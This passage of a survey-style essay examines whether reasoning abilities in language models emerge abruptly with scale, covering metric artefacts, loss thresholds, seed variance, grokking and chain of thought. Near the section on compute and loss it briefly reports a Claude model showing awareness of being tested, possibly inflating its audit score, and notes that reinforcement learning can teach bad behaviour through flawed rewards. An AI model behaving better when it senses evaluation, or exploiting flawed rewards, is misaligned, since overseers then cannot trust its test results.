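Wei's group had already considered part of the objection. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved even at sizes where its accuracy was near chance. However, the jumps remained when they rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this reply, because they show that BLEU itself rises sharply when the error rate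 per token falls slightly.

Berti and colleagues object to the replacement measure, token edit distance. If the correct sum is 9,724 and a model answers 2,724, the edit distance can be only 1, although the answer is off by 7,000. Smooth improvement on this measure may therefore reflect answers that look more like the correct one, more than it reflects better arithmetic.

They also criticise a survey in which Schaeffer's group found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The survey divided a model family's total improvement by its typical improvement from one size to the next, and by Berti's account it required a result above 100 to count as possible emergence. A family whose accuracy goes from 5 to 10, 20 and then 90 percent has a total improvement of 85 points and a typical step of 10, so its result is only 8.5, even though many people would call the last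 step a jump.

The objection also doesn't explain why the underlying improvement was so fast. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8 to 80 percent as the model grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Under the formula above, accuracy is the exponential of minus the total loss on the answer, so that loss must have fallen from 2.53 to 0.22, a factor of 11 regardless of how many tokens the answer has. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the same increase in size lowers the average loss on ordinary text by less than a fifth.

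The exact-match rule alone therefore did not turn ordinary progress into a jump. The model was improving far faster at predicting digits than at predicting text in general. That improvement may have been smooth, since there is no GPT-3 model between the two sizes to check, but changing the metric does not explain why it was so steep or why it happened between those sizes. Wei and colleagues similarly call all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation.

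### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, answered the objection with new training runs. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 training runs on smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, using 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture, so their losses were comparable.

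When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve on each of 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and the word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. On those, all three larger models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller runs stayed close to guessing throughout.

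To check whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which Schaeffer's group had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

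Here $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower values are better. The threshold near 2.2 remained on both measures.

The Brier score fell somewhat before the threshold, but this does not necessarily show the gradual progress that the objection predicts, because the score can fall without any progress on the questions. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, although neither uses the question. On both examinations, models scored below 0.75 only after the threshold.

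Du and colleagues then compared Schaeffer's LaMDA results with such baselines and concluded that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks. This comparison depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer's group had scaled the scores.

Wei's group had found a related problem with using the loss on the correct answer. As LaMDA models grew, that loss fell on three multiple-choice tasks, but so did the loss on the wrong answers. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. A model can learn what answers generally look like well before it can tell right ones from wrong ones, so a measure may improve smoothly because it tracks the easier skill.

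These replies are strongest for multiple-choice examinations, which are not mainly tests of multi-step reasoning. Du et al. did not apply continuous measures to GSM8K, the benchmark in their set that depends most on chains of steps. They scored it by exact match, so the arithmetic of $p^{L}$ could still explain part of its threshold. Scores also climb gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss is below 2.2. That figure is specific to one collection of text and one vocabulary, so it cannot serve as a threshold for other models.

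Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity but performed very differently on emergent tasks after a change in the kind of data.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) supports the view that some thresholds are real. They mixed invented biographies into web text and found that when the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. They found a similar threshold in model size. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on unseen text, which is a continuous measure. This is good evidence that the thresholds are not purely an effect of measurement, but the experiment tested memorised facts rather than reasoning.

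### The luck of the training run

Most scaling charts show one training run at each size. Two runs with the same data and settings still differ in their random starting parameters and the order of the examples, both set by a number called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the jump comes from this randomness.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well and others mostly failing. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from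 failure to success.

An invented example shows how this produces emergence. Suppose a failed run scores 0, a successful run scores 90 percent, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score rises evenly, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 percent. But a developer who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 0 or 90. The results might be 0, 0, 90 and 90, which looks like a threshold at the third size. Another developer using different seeds might see the jump one size earlier.

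Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored each sum by the model's highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring alone does not explain the clusters. There was also a real minimum size for success. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads (units that relate tokens to one another) in each layer. Models with a single layer added numbers of the training lengths perfectly but failed on longer ones, however wide the network was. Most runs succeeded only at sizes above the minimum, so a chart based on single runs would usually put the minimum too high.

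Hundreds of pretraining runs on real text would cost too much, so the researchers approximated them. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final attention layer and output layer, and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, or higher. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around 25 percent or higher. With a model three times as large, all runs reached that level when only 10 percent of the mixture was MMLU questions. The smaller model's split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers and was statistically significant, while the loss on the training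 text formed a single cluster.

A score near zero on MMLU is worse than guessing, and it means the model did not produce a valid choice at all. The groups differed in whether the model had relearned the answer format, which is a fairly modest skill. The same skill might explain part of Du's threshold on MMLU and C-Eval, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start in Du's experiments. Du's group attributes the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

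A third experiment trained models to turn invented English statements, such as "My unicorn does move", into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Most three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the wrong rule. In this case, the extra layers made models more consistent but did not determine which rule they learned. Alignment training faces a similar problem when its examples fit both the intended rule and another one.

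How far seed effects extend to frontier models is uncertain. Du's three larger models were each trained only once, yet all began to improve at about the same loss. If the seed had mattered a lot, their thresholds should have varied more, but three runs are too few to rule out a large effect.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed finished models, 1,186 on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Smooth growth in every model would produce this result, but so would a threshold at a different size for each model family, because pooling thousands of models with different data and training would blur the thresholds together.

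### Phase transitions in small transformers

Researchers can follow a change from one training step to the next in models small enough to train with little compute. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Hong and Hong trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare. They tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words, and how varied its vocabulary was. Early in training, these measures changed together at a distinct point that was not visible in the ordinary loss curves, as the model moved from random fragments to coherent words.

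This shows that behaviour can change abruptly even in a small model, but it is weaker evidence of an abrupt change inside the network. A five-letter word is real only if its letters fit together, so the count of real words can jump even when the model improves gradually at choosing each letter, as with exact-match scoring. Hong and Hong also used statistical measures that do not depend on a pass mark, but their result comes from one small model and concerns spelling, which is very different from reasoning.

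The better-known small-scale case is grokking, which Power and colleagues found in small networks that learned arithmetic with remainders. The networks first fitted their training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to solve the new ones. Their internal representations had come to match the structure of the arithmetic, so grokking is closer to emergence in the physicist's sense than any benchmark curve is. It does not meet Wei's definition, because the networks stay the same size.

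Hong and Hong describe later work that found the internal structure forming gradually while test accuracy was still flat. A real and general ability can therefore appear suddenly even when its cause is gradual. According to Berti and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced grokking outside artificial arithmetic, on questions that require combining several real-world facts, after adding facts to the training data.

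### Which claims stand

Wei is still right that a large model can have an ability that, for practical purposes, every small model in its family lacks. Exact success is often the right standard, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and one false step invalidates a proof. Partial credit can show that a small model is improving, but it does not make the model's answers usable.

The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei gives the example of instruction following, which seemed to need 68 billion parameters until other researchers obtained similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Pretraining loss is a better measure than size for comparing models that share their data and vocabulary. Emergent abilities, as Wei defines them, may still be predictable. An exact-match score of zero cannot be extrapolated, but a finer measure of the same model might be, and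 how well this works depends on the forecasting method.

Schaeffer's group is right that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is poor evidence of a jump in the model's ability, and that short tests can fail to detect a weak ability. But the broader claim that emergence is only a product of the metric does not hold, because Du's, Gu's and Zhao's groups all found thresholds or separate clusters using continuous measures, though mostly in examinations, memorised facts and small models.

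No one has yet shown whether multi-step reasoning in large models emerges suddenly or only appears to because of how it is scored. Long answers make a misleading jump in scores especially likely, but a real threshold is also possible, for instance if a task needs several skills that a model acquires at different times. To tell the two apart, researchers would need continuous scores for both the steps and the answers, from several training runs at closely spaced model sizes.

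A developer looking for early signs of a dangerous ability can use part of that recipe now, by giving partial credit and testing small models on many more questions. Given the seed results, a test that finds no such signs is only partly reassuring. If the small model came from an unlucky run, another run at the same size might already have the ability.

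## Why pretraining produces reasoning

Some tokens are hard to predict without working something out. If a web page shows "4,817 × 36 =", a model that has never seen this product can give the next digits a high probability only by calculating them. Pretraining lowers the loss on all tokens, including these, so it favours any internal procedure that predicts them correctly.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this point more generally. It describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor because likely tokens can be given short codes. A method, such as the rule for carrying digits in a long sum, usually takes less space than the answers it produces. This explains why reasoning would lower the loss, but not how training finds such methods or why they would work on new problems.

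### What "scale" includes

A developer can increase the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the quality of the data, or algorithmic efficiency, which is how far the loss falls for a given amount of compute. The formula $C \approx 6ND$ includes only the first two.

Early thresholds for reasoning usually referred to parameters. In the catalogue by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 needed 175 billion to beat chance on MMLU, and LaMDA needed 68 billion before a chain of thought helped it with word problems. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini did far better on MMLU with 3.8 billion:

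| | GPT-3 (2020) | Phi-3-mini (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3.3 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²² |
| MMLU score | 44% | 69% |

Training Phi-3-mini took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, so better data and methods must explain much of the difference. Microsoft trained it on heavily filtered web pages and text written by other language models, so the total compute behind it includes training and running those models. Phi-3-mini also did very badly on word problems that contained an irrelevant clause, which shows that passing an old threshold doesn't guarantee robust reasoning.

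Smaller models also caught up with larger ones in mathematics. In 2022, Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, solved 33.6 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems. Two years later, the base model in *DeepSeekMath*, with 7 billion parameters, solved 36.2 percent. DeepSeek had started from a model trained on code and continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. The threshold of about 100 billion parameters therefore reflected the data and methods of the early 2020s rather than a minimum size for reasoning.

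The amount of compute a better algorithm saves can depend on the scale of training, so a developer with a large compute budget can gain much more from it than one with a small budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text through a memory of fixed size. At about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to perform equally well. At 10¹⁷ it needed 28 times as much, and extrapolation gives 91 times at the compute used when the transformer appeared in 2017.

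### Compute and loss as yardsticks

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's pretraining losses two weeks earlier. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor and understand their models better.

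The figures weaken the case for using training compute as a measure of ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated recent gains and made a model's loss a much better indicator of its ability than its compute. Compute still matters for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

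backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute. The distinction has legal consequences because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOPs to define a frontier model.

Loss also has limits as a measure. The capability index below is Anthropic's version of a scale combining many benchmarks, developed by the research group Epoch AI. The numbers come from 机器之心.

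| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses are comparable only within a company, because each company measured its models on its own text. Within each company, the newest models have both the lowest loss and the highest index. But o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable.

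Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. A developer could make the loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, and lose almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model. The limit would also push laboratories towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, in which models can learn bad behaviour from flawed rewards.

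Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of misbehaviour in four recent Claude models as preliminary evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. The largest, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score.

OpenAI's pretraining loss curve shows roughly when pretraining contributed to progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This suggests that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining.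 However, a change of tokenizer could distort the early part of the curve, and OpenAI's test set, taken from its own code, is small.

Better pretraining seems to improve what a model can work out internally. OpenAI found that as the loss falls, its models can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. Since the models write out no steps on these tasks, their ability must be explained by what the network learns.

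### Combining skills

A word problem may need five skills: understanding what each sentence describes, keeping track of who has what, converting units, choosing the right operation and doing the arithmetic. Suppose a model applies each skill correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. It then solves the problem with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = q^5$$

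Suppose a problem requires five skills, and a model applies each one correctly with independent probability $q$. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $q^5$, which is 3 percent when $q$ is 0.5, 33 percent at 0.8, 59 percent at 0.9 and 95 percent at 0.99. Steady progress on the separate skills produces a steep rise in success on the whole problem.

The calculation is the same as for exact-match scoring of long answers, but the cause of the jump is different. Giving credit for each correct digit can remove the jump in a long sum. In the word problem, a model that chooses the wrong operation fails even if its arithmetic is perfect, so the jump appears under any scoring rule based on whether the problem was solved. A tester can check this explanation by measuring the model's success rate on each of the five skills separately and seeing whether the product of those rates predicts its success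 rate on the whole problem. The prediction will be too low if the model tends to succeed or fail at the skills together.

The formula takes for granted that a model can combine the skills it has. It could not have learned every combination from examples. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of four, some 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that a falling loss implies competence on combinations anyway:

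1. Only the excess loss, the part above the floor set by the unpredictability of text, reflects the model's mistakes. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's total loss was barely below Gopher's, but its excess loss was 19 percent lower.
2. The excess loss includes failures of understanding. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows who "they" are. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on a question about it, and all of that is excess.
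3. Each piece of text requires several skills, drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood the piece, and Arora and Goyal assume that its loss on them closely follows its excess loss.
4. Because the skills are mixed at random, the mistakes cannot all fall on texts that need the same few skills without the total being small. This gives a lower bound on the model's competence at most skills, wherever the mistakes are.
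5. If someone joins the texts in pairs, each pair has about twice as much loss as a single text. Halving the loss therefore makes pairs of texts as reliable as single texts were before. The same bound that held for single skills now holds for pairs of skills.

In the scaling law, ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the excess loss, which takes 100 times the compute. If a model is competent at single skills, one such increase makes it about equally competent at pairs of skills. A second increase, to 10,000 times the original compute, makes it competent at sets of four. Within the theory, these gains are guaranteed minimums, and real models may improve faster.

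Arora and Goyal expect competence to grow gradually and prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead derives a sharp transition. In its framework, models build advanced skills from concepts and simpler skills, and a model can do a task only if links connect every pair of skills the task needs.

Random networks show why requiring skills to be connected can produce a threshold. When skills average fewer than one link each, connected groups stay tiny. At an average of 1.5 links, one group contains 58 percent of all skills, and five skills picked at random all belong to it 7 percent of the time. At two links, the group contains 80 percent of all skills, and five random skills all belong to it 32 percent of the time. Which of the two theories fits better depends on how skills support one another inside a real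 model, which neither theory measures.

For reasoning, a more serious gap in Arora and Goyal's argument is that their sets of skills have no order, so the theory does not show that a model can use the result of one skill as the input to the next. The theory also assumes the scaling law, so it cannot explain how training produces a network that follows it. Because the loss is an average, the theory cannot predict how fast a model improves in a specialised field such as mathematics.

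Its central claim about new combinations has some support from tests of a large model. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) asked models to write a few sentences on a random topic that showed all of several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, although most such combinations were unlikely to occur in its training data.

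### Why local data make steps useful

A second explanation, in which the order of steps matters, is based on how training text groups subjects. Thinking a problem through provides no new data from the world, so it is not obvious why intermediate steps should help. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski et al., 2023) argues that they help because experience is local. People see what is near them, and documents likewise mention things that belong together. Many documents say that Paris is the capital of France, and many describe the climate of Paris, but few directly describe the climate of France's capital. A model asked about that climate will more often be right if it first states that the capital is Paris.

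A small example shows where the benefit comes from. Three variables, A, B and C, can each be 0 or 1. A is 1 half the time, B matches A 90 percent of the time, and C matches B 80 percent of the time. C depends on A only through B. The training data contain many samples of A with B, and many of B with C, but none of A with C.

A model that must predict C directly from A has no examples to learn from. Its safest guess is how often C is 1 overall, which is 0.5. If it predicts B first, it can use both relationships it has seen:

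$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

If the model writes one value of B and then one value of C, the results have the correct frequencies over many attempts. For this to work, the model must base C on B and ignore A once B is known, even though no training sample contained all three. The neighbourhoods must also overlap, because the intermediate step would be useless if no sample contained both B and C.

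Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this result for chains of variables. They then tested it by training small transformers on samples from networks of 100 variables with random dependencies. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of related variables, and some related pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, the models gave more accurate estimates when they predicted intermediate variables first than when they answered directly. This advantage disappeared when the samples grouped mostly unrelated variables. Models that trained on local samples and reasoned in steps also needed less data than models that trained on all the variables at once.

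This explains why a model trained only to predict text could benefit from steps that nobody taught it to write. The explanation is less useful for problems where the hard part is deciding what to write first. For example, a proof may need an intermediate result that no document has linked to the question or the answer.

### Delayed generalisation and the two-hop circuit

A network can also learn to link facts without writing anything down. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how grokking, or delayed generalisation, can produce two-hop inference (combining two facts to reach a third). For example, "Dracula's author is Bram Stoker" and "Bram Stoker's birthplace is Dublin" are linked by Stoker, the bridge, and together imply that Dracula's author was born in Dublin.

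The researchers generated an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, or 40,000 in all, so that real-world knowledge could not help. They trained a transformer from scratch on all the single facts and many of the two-hop conclusions, and held back other conclusions for testing. Five percent of the single facts appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-hop conclusion.

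The researchers set aside some of the facts. After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations of the other facts was at most 9.2 percent. That accuracy kept rising and came close to 100 percent after roughly 50 times as many steps. The network never learned to generalise to combinations of the set-aside facts.

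Wang and colleagues explained both results by examining the network's layers, which process the input one after another. They altered internal values to see which ones affected the answer, and traced a circuit that forms during the long second phase:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce a representation of the bridge entity.
2. Meanwhile, the network carries the second relation, such as "birthplace", forward to the upper layers.
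3. The upper layers look up the second fact, using the bridge and that relation, and produce the answer.

The circuit requires storing less than memorising every conclusion does. The 40,000 facts allow about 800,000 two-hop conclusions, while the circuit needs each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. Training that penalises large parameters eventually favours the solution that stores less. This fits another finding from the same work, that generalisation came sooner when the training data contained more two-hop conclusions per single fact, while the total amount of data mattered much less.

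The failure on the set-aside facts has the same cause. Training never used those facts as the second hop, so the network did not store them in the upper layers, where the circuit retrieves second-hop facts. When Wang and colleagues made the layers share parameters, so that a fact stored once was available at both stages, generalisation to those facts improved. The network did generalise to the set-aside facts on a second task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age, because it could look up both values in the same layers and then compare them.

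This is the clearest account of a reasoning procedure forming during training, but the conditions differ greatly from ordinary pretraining. The network was trained on the same examples many times, while large models are trained on most documents only once or a few times. Common facts recur on the web in many forms, so a similar procedure could form at different times for different facts, which would hardly affect the average loss.

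### What the training text contributes

If pretraining teaches procedures, documents that demonstrate them should matter more for reasoning than documents that contain the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if training had given a particular document slightly more weight. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions.

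The most influential documents contained the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 37 percent for the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to the reasoning questions, but tended to show how to do that kind of problem. For a question about the slope of a line, they included code that computed the slope and explanations of the formula. The same documents also influenced answers to other slope questions with different numbers, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on its own set of documents.

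These results are evidence against simple recall, but they do not show that the models would reason equally well about a procedure missing from the data. The tasks also took only a few steps, the method is an approximation, and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data. Still, the factual questions are a useful control, because the same method found their answers in the same sample.

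Code was over-represented among the influential documents, and training experiments support its importance. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Including code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent compared with training on text alone. This may be because code makes dependent steps explicit, with later lines using values that earlier lines computed, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

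*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) found that more code helped with mathematics and tasks with structured answers, but hurt on some tests of language and world knowledge. The type of mathematical text also matters. DeepSeek got large gains on its tests from mathematical web pages, but no notable improvement from a collection of research papers. Research papers often skip routine steps, which may make them poor examples for a small model.

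Arora and Goyal's theory offers one reason for such differences. At the same loss, text that requires more skills per passage gives a stronger guarantee of competence. But text that is harder to predict may also be harder to learn from, so developers cannot use the theory to decide which data to buy.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied the stages of training more systematically in *EvoLM*. They trained over 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, changing the amount of general pretraining, additional pretraining on mathematics, and later training. The benefits of general pretraining levelled off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 used for Chinchilla. Beyond that range, more general text did not reliably improve reasoning after the later stages, and sometimes made it worse.

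Additional pretraining on mathematics helped, but it also made models forget some of what they had learned. Mixing in about 5 percent of general text largely prevented this. With too little mathematical pretraining, later fine-tuning worked less well and reinforcement learning could lower scores. The performance of these small models depended on how well the data matched the eventual task and on the total amount of training.

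### Signs of these mechanisms in large models

Researchers have found parts of the two-hop circuit in models trained on ordinary text. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested whether changing a prompt to refer indirectly to the bridge entity strengthened the model's internal representation of that entity. They found substantial evidence for the first hop, which increased with model size. Evidence for the second hop was weaker and did not increase with size. This is what we would expect from Wang's circuit if large models often lack a usable copy of the second fact in their upper layers.

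*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a two-step inference inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before it produced "Austin". Replacing that representation with one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the intermediate step helped cause the answer. The model also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so inference and association both contributed to the response.

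Neither study shows that these circuits formed by grokking, because neither followed them through pretraining. Researchers have directly tested the benefit of locality only in small networks. To test it in a frontier model, they would need to know which ideas occur together in the training text, and the leading companies do not publish that text.

Scale may also affect a model's representations differently depending on the subject. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compared models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on more than 25,000 chains of thought in law, science, code and mathematics. It measured how many independent directions were needed to describe 95 percent of the variation in the models' internal states. In law, the number fell from 501 in the 8-billion model to 274 in the 70-billion model, so the larger model's states were more compact. In science and mathematics, the geometry hardly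 changed. In code, the states formed clearer clusters.

If larger models simply had more of one general reasoning mechanism, the change should be similar in all four subjects. However, the comparison covers only two model sizes, and a compact pattern does not show that an argument is correct. Legal texts often follow standard forms, so the larger model may have learned those forms better without reasoning more reliably about new cases.

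## What writing out the steps adds

The two-hop circuit looks up its second fact in later layers than its first. A third lookup would need still later layers, so the number of layers limits how many lookups a model can chain in one pass. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can start again at the first layer with the result in its input.

### A fixed number of layers for each token

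A transformer processes the tokens of its input in parallel, one layer after another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process but adds no layers. This fixes the number of operations that can be done in sequence, each depending on the one before, however hard the question is.

Writing out steps lets a model do more calculations in sequence. Software adds each new token to the input and runs all the layers again, so after 100 tokens a calculation in Llama-3.1-8B can have passed through 3,200 layers in sequence. Later tokens can also draw on internal values from earlier positions, but each layer can read only values from lower layers. A result from the last layer can influence later work only through the token the model wrote, so the text is part of the calculation whether or not anyone reads it. In a model with a vocabulary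 of 50,257 tokens, one token carries at most 16 bits, so the model has to spell out a complicated result over several tokens.

### Five people changing rooms

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cem, Dana and Eli start in rooms 1 to 5, and a list describes a series of swaps. A model that writes the state after each swap produces something like this:

| Swap | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
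| Start | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dana | Eli |
| Ana and Ben | Ben | Ana | Cem | Dana | Eli |
| Ben and Cem | Cem | Ana | Ben | Dana | Eli |
| Ana and Eli | Cem | Eli | Ben | Dana | Ana |

Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so each line takes the same amount of work whether there are three swaps or a thousand. The order of the swaps affects who ends up in which room. If Ben and Cem swap before Ana and Ben do, the first three rooms hold Ben, Cem and Ana instead of Cem, Ana and Ben.

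To answer in one pass, the model must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers. It could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds of merging and a million would take twenty, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the layers can carry out. For up to four people, some shortcuts need only a fixed number of rounds, but most complexity theorists believe that no such shortcut exists for five.

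*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on rearrangements of five items, with and without visible reasoning. When the model had to combine two rearrangements without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 tests and usually copied the second rearrangement. When it wrote out its steps, it was right in 96. Writing out steps also let it pass all 50 tests with 32 rearrangements, but with 256 it got every intermediate state right in only one of four tests. The limit on layers can't explain the failure to combine two rearrangements without visible reasoning, because that takes only one round of merging. More likely, the model had never learned to do this internally.

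Lee also gave ten models room-swap lists like the one above, five of each length. On lists of 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning in text, and four other models solved none. Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at every length.

Lee then asked models only to list the swaps and used a program to combine them. Seven models, including the four that had solved none before, got every list right, but a small commercial model still solved at most one of the five longest. The larger models had therefore struggled to combine the swaps, not to read them. The sample was small, with five lists per length, and Lee's company is developing this method.

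### What mathematicians have proved

How much writing helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can solve in each case:

| Steps written | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and "majority" |
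| About log $n$ | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About $n$ | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the five rooms |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of $n$ |

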